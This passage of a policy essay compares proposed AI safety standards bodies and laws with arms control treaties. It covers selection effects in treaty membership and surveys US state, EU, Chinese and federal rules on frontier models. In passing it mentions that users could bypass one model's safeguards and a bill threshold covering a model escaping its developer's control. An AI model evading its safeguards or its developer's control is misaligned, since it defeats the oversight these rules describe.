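The comparison with arms control is already common. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, describes Anthropic's appeal to its rivals as an unprecedented regime of "AI arms control". Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them, and that American guardrails would be symbolic at best if China and Europe followed different rules. Hassabis made a similar point in February 2025, well before he proposed a body that would start with volunteers.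 He said that rules to control AI only work when most nations agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make a harsher argument about treaties between states. They argue that American courts would enforce an AI treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They add that the country that complied would stop learning about the weapons it had given up while the country that cheated continued to learn about them.

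The case against an agreement with missing signatories is strong. The actors most likely to cause a disaster are the least likely to sign, so the agreement burdens the least dangerous actors and shifts money, talent and power to the others. It may also reassure the public, who then see less need for other defences.

These writers' evidence is weaker than their argument. Dodge and Hochberg rely on Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and on the Soviet Union, but both countries were parties to the treaties they broke. Those cases show the need to catch members who cheat, which is a different problem from countries that never join. Fauchet points out more hopefully that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the nuclear powers that never joined the main treaty haven't used one either, so the treaty can't be much of the reason.

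### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate disarmament.

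India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has some but doesn't admit it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. So the countries that most wanted the bomb largely stayed out or left, which is consistent with the objection.

But few other countries built nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and by 2025 nine did. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline for judging the treaty, since some of the countries he worried about were American allies who could rely on American weapons. Still, about 190 countries belong to the treaty, and most of them gave up the option of building nuclear weapons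 while some of their neighbours kept it.

The members also made it harder for outsiders to buy nuclear equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts such sales.

Someone outside the treaty could still help members cheat. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which were members when he started dealing with them. His network is probably the closest thing in nuclear history to an open-weight release. But his customers still needed uranium, factories and years of work before they could build anything, and Libya never managed it.

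### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. In the three decades since, the only confirmed tests have been those of India and Pakistan in May 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. India and Pakistan stopped after a few weeks and still haven't signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is the best example of an agreement that changed what non-signatories did, or at least coincided with a change.

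The selection effect explains some of it. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. They had decades of test data and were building computers to simulate explosions, so they gave up relatively little by signing. France and China are better evidence for the treaty. Both hurried through a last series of tests during the negotiations and then stopped.

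The treaty's supporters started monitoring the missing countries before they joined. They built a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories that detect shock waves, underwater sound and radioactive particles, and it picked up all six North Korean nuclear tests. An AI standards body could likewise test models from developers that have not joined. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 without an agreement with Moonshot, and any published model can be tested the same way.

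However, signatories can demand an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force, so no one had the right to inspect when the United States accused China in February 2026 of a small secret test in 2020. China denied it, and the monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a test. The informal ban may also be weakening. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

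### The Mine Ban Treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas did not join, so the treaty began without most of the countries with the largest armies.

Treaty members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade nearly disappeared. For a long time, the United States behaved almost as if it had joined. It had already banned exports in 1992, and it hardly used mines after the 1991 Gulf War. One explanation is that campaigners had made landmines a symbol of harm to civilians, and governments outside the treaty also wanted to avoid the stigma. That stigma did not stop Russia from laying mines across large parts of Ukraine after its 2022 invasion. In 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine was a treaty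 member and had promised not to accept them.

Five members that border Russia then left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not allow suspension. Under the treaty, a member that is at war also cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

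The objection is most convincing when an outsider becomes a threat, because a country that accepted a handicap while outsiders were distant or peaceful may then stop accepting it. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. But Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in the treaty, so a dangerous neighbour does not always lead a country to withdraw.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

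The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons. Israel never signed it, and Egypt and Syria signed without ratifying. Western governments have suspected some of these countries of biological weapons research, but there is no public evidence that any country outside the treaty built a programme as large as the one the Soviet Union ran while belonging to it.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's documents, ran that programme. Shortly after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed smallpox, plague and anthrax as weapons. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after defectors described the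 programme to Western intelligence.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so there was little chance of detecting Soviet cheating. The United States had abandoned its own offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. Anyone who judged the treaty by counting its members would therefore have credited it with American restraint and missed the Soviet violations.

Negotiators began trying to add inspections in the 1990s, but the talks failed in 2001. Part of the difficulty is physical. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, an example that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. An inspector would therefore have to look closely at legitimate factories full of commercial secrets. Daley adds that the talks also broke down over ordinary politics, including disputes about biodefence and export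 controls.

The Soviet case suggests that an AI standards body would need to monitor its members as well as recruit the missing developers. If it spent all its effort on recruiting, it could overlook a member that submitted one model for review and used another internally.

### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the well-behaved?

Political scientists have argued about the selection effect for 30 years. The modern dispute began with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that countries obey most treaties and concluded that penalties were rarely necessary.

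Downs and his colleagues thought that countries obey most treaties because most treaties require little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how much it changes what a country would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement gives members more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In simple form, a member complies if *g*(*d*) ≤ *P*, where *d* is the depth, *g*(*d*) is the gain from cheating and *P* is the expected punishment. When *d* is near zero, every member complies and *P* hardly matters. Their game theory and examples from arms control, trade and the environment show why high compliance can mislead, but do not measure how often it does.

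Two papers in the same 2005 issue of the *American Political Science Review* tried to measure how accepting a treaty rule affects a country's behavior. Both studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) rules, which forbids countries to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade without the Fund's approval. Countries can belong to the IMF for years before accepting Article VIII, so researchers can compare members that have accepted it with members that have not. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that accepted the rule restricted payments less.

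Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that those countries would have behaved well without signing. Suppose a country signs if *aX* + *u* > 0 and complies if *bX* + *cS* + *v* > 0. *X* is what researchers can measure, such as economic growth, and *S* is 1 if the country has signed and 0 if it has not. The terms *u* and *v* contain everything researchers can't measure, such as political will, and *c* is the effect of signing. If political will raises both *u* and *v*, an estimate of *c* from a simple comparison of signers and non-signers will include the effect of political will. When von Stein used a statistical model that estimated signing and complying together and allowed for such hidden causes, most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared. She also noted that the IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the rule, so those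 that accepted it had already shown they could comply.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They matched countries that had signed with countries that had seemed about as likely to sign but had not, and still found that signing affected how countries behaved.

Neither method is decisive. Matching can't account for political will, because it only deals with differences that researchers can measure. Von Stein's approach tries to deal with hidden differences, but its results depend on assumptions about them that no data can confirm. The safest reading is that selection explains some of the good behaviour of treaty members, and that how much it explains depends on the treaty.

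In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the NPT with non-members. They adjusted for each state's willingness to bind itself, which they estimated from its record of joining other treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the most relevant finding for AI because it concerns a dangerous technology and a treaty that some prominent states never joined. But only a couple of dozen countries have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons, so a few cases strongly affect the result. The NPT also came with inspections, export restrictions and American pressure, so the estimate cannot show what a promise alone would have achieved.

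SAFA would have too few members for researchers to use any of these methods. More simply, each developer could publish its testing practices before it joined, and an outsider could check two years later which practices had changed. If a member had postponed a profitable launch because of a shared rule, that would be stronger evidence than a long list of signatures.

### When inspection reveals too much

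Arms control is rare even between governments that would both save money by agreeing to it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each side needs to see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but what inspectors see may also help an enemy plan an attack. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they don't reach a deal.

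Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great-power arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's fear had a basis. American intelligence had used United Nations inspections to spy on the government in Baghdad, as news reports revealed in 1999.

Daley describes how close the superpowers came to a full ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because the two governments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake with instruments alone, but inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

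He then applies the problem to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a set amount of computing power. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and usage records. These could also reveal how fast the other country can mobilise its computers and which sites do military work. The inspected government would therefore hold data back. The other would become more suspicious and ask for more, which would make the first more afraid of spying. Better analysis tools might make this worse, because they extract more secrets from the same data.

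Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". Inspectors' equipment would separate information about compliance from all other information, and the inspected side could check what information left the site. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

An AI developer may fear that a reviewer will leak its methods to a competitor, much as a government may fear that a foreign inspector will spy. The developer's risk is milder because the developer can sue an auditor that breaks a confidentiality contract, a remedy governments don't have against foreign spies. Review within one country should therefore be able to go much deeper than inspection between rival states.

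The problem may be smallest for open-weight models. A developer that plans to publish its weights next month gives away few secrets by showing them to a tester now. It would still want to hide its training data and methods, but a tester does not need those to check whether the model can break into a network. The main risk is that a foreign government would use its early access for its own attacks, and using a domestic tester would avoid that risk.

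### Where the comparison fails

Treaties bind states, while a standards body binds companies. Rules for companies are easier to enforce, because the American government can compel OpenAI to do things that no international body could compel the United States to do. However, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier labs can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. As Kahn points out, a standards body also would not stop a country from developing a powerful model for its own military, since that country would have no interest in selling the model to Americans.

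The second difference, copying, is a much stronger argument against voluntary review. India's bomb did not give Brazil one, but published model weights spread around the world in minutes, according to the reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. In nuclear arms control, one country out of 190 staying outside a treaty is a local problem. If one AI developer out of ten stays out of voluntary review, it could supply every criminal who has the hardware to run its model. The article compares this with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, but it still argues for a ban on dangerous open models that fail their assessments.

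Treaties also gave their members practical benefits. A country that joined the NPT could import reactors, and a poor country with minefields could expect help clearing them. Voluntary AI review has so far offered little beyond prestige and good relations with Washington.

| Agreement | What members receive | How others can detect a breach | What one outsider can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civilian nuclear technology | IAEA inspections | Designs and parts, which take years to use |
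| Test ban | Data from the monitoring network | Monitoring stations; inspections only once in force | Little |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Help with clearing mines | Members' reports and campaigners' research | Mines, by the shipment |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A promise of scientific exchange | No inspectors | Samples and know-how |
| Voluntary AI review | Prestige and early feedback | Review of submitted models; anyone can test open weights | The complete model, by download |

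Nuclear programmes take many years, so NPT members could notice a problem, argue about it and respond, but an open-weight developer might match a closed model within months. The test ban needed about two decades of technical groundwork by an international group of seismologists, according to Daley, and an AI equivalent could not wait that long.

### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026, is AI's closest equivalent to an international agreement with missing signatories. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so only a few of the signatories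 build general-purpose models close to the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes AI video, and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images.

The signatories want a shared framework for evaluating advanced models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), evaluations would cover malicious use and loss of control, and developers would disclose known risks. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

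Downs and his colleagues would probably have called this a shallow agreement, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already let outsiders test their models. Cohere, whose safety framework ranked last among the 12 that Stelling and colleagues rated, would have to change more to comply. If the agreement has any effect, it should appear first at companies like Cohere.

Two features make the call more useful than its missing signatories suggest. First, its planned public directory of non-sensitive evaluation results could, like the test ban's monitoring network, inform people in countries that never signed, and it could include tests of non-members' models. Second, Mistral, which publishes weights, and Hugging Face both signed. If Hugging Face agreed to hold back a model with alarming test results, that would slow the model's spread a little, but the published accounts of the call mention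 no such duty.

The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Six days later, both countries joined the United States and seven others in signing the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chain security, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The United States had not signed the Paris call either, and none of the six governments behind that call was among the ten original signatories in San Francisco, although the Netherlands expected to sign a week later.

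### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It may stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not oblige either country to test AI models.

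The two governments also disagree about who should run any international body. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries and not led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that Beijing wants rules mainly to slow down a rival it is trying to catch up with. They may be right, but a country can follow a rule it wanted for selfish reasons, as the established nuclear powers did when they stopped testing.

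In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes distrust on both sides. Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and Washington gets little reassurance from an open safety pledge that no outsider verifies. Dong argues that Cold War negotiators relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections instead of waiting for trust. He recommends rigorous tests of a model's most troubling capabilities before its release.

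Proposals differ on how much the US and China should demand of each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours "parallel" action, a term it takes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt tests and safety protocols for its own reasons, without making them conditional on the other's. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, goes further and calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

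The separate moratoriums that ended Soviet and American nuclear testing are a good precedent for parallel action, which does not require either side to show the other its secrets. But parallel action will only produce measures that each government wanted anyway. Wagman's brakes could go further, so they would need the kind of inspection that Coe and Vaynman think rivals find so hard to accept.

Open-weight models are a sensible place to start. China's internet regulator urged open-model developers in 2025 to strengthen their assessments of security flaws, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). Chinese officials have some reason to worry about what their companies publish, since criminals in China can download the models too. If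 each government tested its own developers' weights before publication and shared the method, CAISI could repeat the tests afterwards to check whether China had reported its results honestly. But Beijing also sees open models as a strategic asset and may not want to delay their release.

### An IAEA or a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI

Scholars have borrowed more directly from the nuclear treaties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor whether countries properly regulated their own frontier developers. A second agreement, modelled on the NPT, would let a country import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its rules. This addresses the lack of a reward for joining, since chips would play the part that reactors did in 1968. (Altman's proposed forum also certifies countries,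 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).)

Belfield thinks AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His plan would register every advanced chip under a unique identity and use random audits to confirm where the chips are.

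He acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train strong models with far less computing power or to spread the training over many sites. Daley raises the related problem that models now gain ability by working longer on each question after training, so a limit on training is a less and less reliable guide to what a model can do.

For its first decades, the IAEA mostly inspected sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the NPT, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI agency that reviewed only the models developers submitted would similarly miss any they withheld.

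Other proposals would restrict development itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several earlier schemes and recommends a conditional treaty, under which a network of safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. Aaron Scher goes further in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presents a treaty to halt development soon. He compares developers to people driving towards a cliff in fog, who can't see the edge but know they are getting closer every second.

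The objection about missing signatories is stronger against Scher's treaty than against pre-release review. If every member stopped and one capable country continued, that country might build what the others had given up, and with a clear lead. The treaty would need nearly every country with enough chips to join, and inspectors they all trusted. A review body needs far less and can do some good with only a few members.

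## What binding rules require

Most of the laws that bind frontier developers require them to publish safety plans and report accidents. Few require outside testing, and hardly any require approval before release. China comes closest to requiring approval, but its regulator mainly checks the content of chatbots' public output and pays much less attention to whether the models could break into a network.

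American officials held back models from two leading companies in the summer of 2026, even though the country had no law on reviewing AI models. Several bills would give the government a proper procedure for holding models back, and one would require a review before each release. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a report when they deploy a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which a review tied to a release date would miss.

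California's SB 53 requires a large developer's report to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer can comply by saying so. The state can fine a developer that violates the law up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model's release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, sooner than California does, and can fine them up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

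Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The audits make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. But an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without running any hacking tests on the model.

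Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private assessors that a government licenses to check a developer's safety practices. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, under which the state will designate IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require any developer to hire one.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure makes lying risky and gives other developers and researchers something to criticise. But a company could honestly report that its model is dangerous, release it anyway, and still meet all its reporting duties.

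### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is similarly capable. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

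A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. However, the Commission can test a model or appoint experts to do so, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, 3% is $3 billion, which is 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

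The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter generally expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign. It must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does, whereas a company that refuses to join a purely voluntary body has no requirements to meet.

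Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements if they publish under a free and open licence. They lose the exemption once their model counts as posing systemic risk, so at the frontier they have the same safety duties as developers of closed models. Enforcement is weaker after release, because the Commission could require the developer to take the weights down but couldn't retrieve copies that others had already made.

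### China's check before launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider submits its assessment to a provincial office, which tries out the service through test accounts before the national regulator decides. Providers generally can't launch until the filing is complete, so the filing requirement works much like a licensing requirement. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

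A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the assessment measures. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from threats to state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of the ones it ought to answer. These thresholds don't measure the model's capabilities, so a model that is very good at attacking computer networks could still pass easily.

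The measures exempt developers who don't offer a service to the Chinese public, so posting weights online does not by itself require a filing. A Chinese company that also runs a chatbot has to file the chatbot. But the tests cover the chatbot with its filters in place, so the regulator learns little from them about what someone could do with the weights after retraining them.

Chinese companies have filed hundreds of services and still kept close to the frontier, so a compulsory check need not severely slow a fast-moving industry. But this is weak evidence that a government can test for dangerous capabilities on the same schedule, because questions about forbidden speech take far fewer resources to write and mark than a simulated attack on a company.

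### How Washington restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did so through an "is-informed" letter, which requires a company to get a licence to export a particular product even though the general rules don't require one. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department acted after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safeguards, and that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have covered the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

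The order concerned foreign nationals because, under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and Fable 5 came back about two weeks later, after the company addressed the department's objections.

At the end of June, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners first. OpenAI widened access later that summer. No statute covered the request, so there was no legal deadline for lifting the restriction and no test that OpenAI had to pass.

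Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, cited these episodes when he introduced a bill to require shutdown switches. His office quotes him as saying that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The administration kept its framework voluntary, perhaps because it had got what it wanted without a new law. Anthropic later drafted a bill that would stop agencies from suspending a model on their own authority, which looks like a response to its experience in June.

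Both interventions worked quickly, and in Anthropic's case the safeguards apparently improved. But both involved American companies with closed models. Export controls generally don't cover information that is already public, so a similar letter would have had no effect on weights already posted. The companies also had little chance to contest the decision, because the export control statute exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review.

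### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft in June and introduced the narrower bill on 23 July. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated Trahan.

The bill sorts developers by size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

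| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model by the time of deployment; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual independent audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
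| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The annual audit checks whether the company followed its framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use. It would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings before officials saw them.

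The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The bill doesn't directly require the company to follow the recommendations, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when correction is mandatory. Without such rules, a company could reject the advice and face embarrassment when a redacted version of the report was published.

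The IVO also applies an odd standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to speed up the search for cancer drugs could therefore justify a larger chance of disaster than one selling a coding assistant. Someone hired to test a model's hacking skills has no special ability to estimate its benefits, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

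A company would not need an assessment before releasing a particular model. It could receive a clean report one day and release a much more capable model the next. The IVO would have to issue a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer held, but by then the public might already be using the model.

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a release by emergency order, which can also cover development and internal use. The Secretary must first find an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An IVO that discovers such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

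The Secretary can first issue an order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output, so a company couldn't avoid the order by distilling the banned model into a new one. Publishing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. But an order issued after the weights were published would bind only the developer and people knowingly acting with it, and would do little about anyone else who had a copy.

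If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could have used an emergency order against Fable 5 only if it found an imminent catastrophe, and safeguards that users can bypass might not meet that test. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country, could argue that this limit didn't apply.

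### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could enforce much of the federal law if they opted in.

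The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years. The July bill has no such limit. It also omits the draft's whistleblower protection, though state protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas where it would override state law.

*Congress moves at tech pace* warns that nothing ties the ban on state laws to the federal duties meant to replace them. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules as compelled speech, states might still be unable to enforce their own, which would leave the country with less regulation than it started with. It says one added sentence would solve the problem, and it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

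### Review by the NSA or an order from a judge

Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November with Republican Mike Lawler, is closer to a true approval scheme. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules on which models are covered, with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would hand over the model along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the NSA would check whether the model could launch a cyberattack or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

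If the government misses its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer may release the model. American merger law has a similar rule, which keeps officials from blocking a deal by doing nothing. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

A review deadline that allows release by default once it passes suits mergers better than AI models, because a court can break up a merged company years later but no one can take back published weights. Default releases would be most likely when several developers submitted models at once, or when a model was so unusual that testers needed longer. Congress could keep the deadline for closed models and require a completed review before a developer publishes weights.

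Sixty days is also long compared with the time between some releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If each substantially modified version needed a full review with an extension, developers would have to submit models much earlier in development or release fewer of them.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. The department could seek a halt only if officials could foresee a near-term danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in losses. The danger would have to come from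 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic's proposal has a harm threshold close to the one in the FRONTIER Act. However, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model and justify the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's proposal keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge to stop it. This protects developers from a hasty or vindictive official, but it delays action when time is short. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but would probably want evidence that a model is about to cause mass harm, and reviewers can rarely show more than that it is capable of causing it.

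The draft is also somewhat at odds with Amodei's call for an agency that could block releases from its first day. Perhaps Anthropic wrote what it thought Congress might pass.

A dash in the table marks a penalty that the published accounts of a law or bill don't give.

| Rule | Who it covers | Outside check | Power to stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | None required | None | $1 million per violation |
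| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | None required | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual audit from 2028 | None | — |
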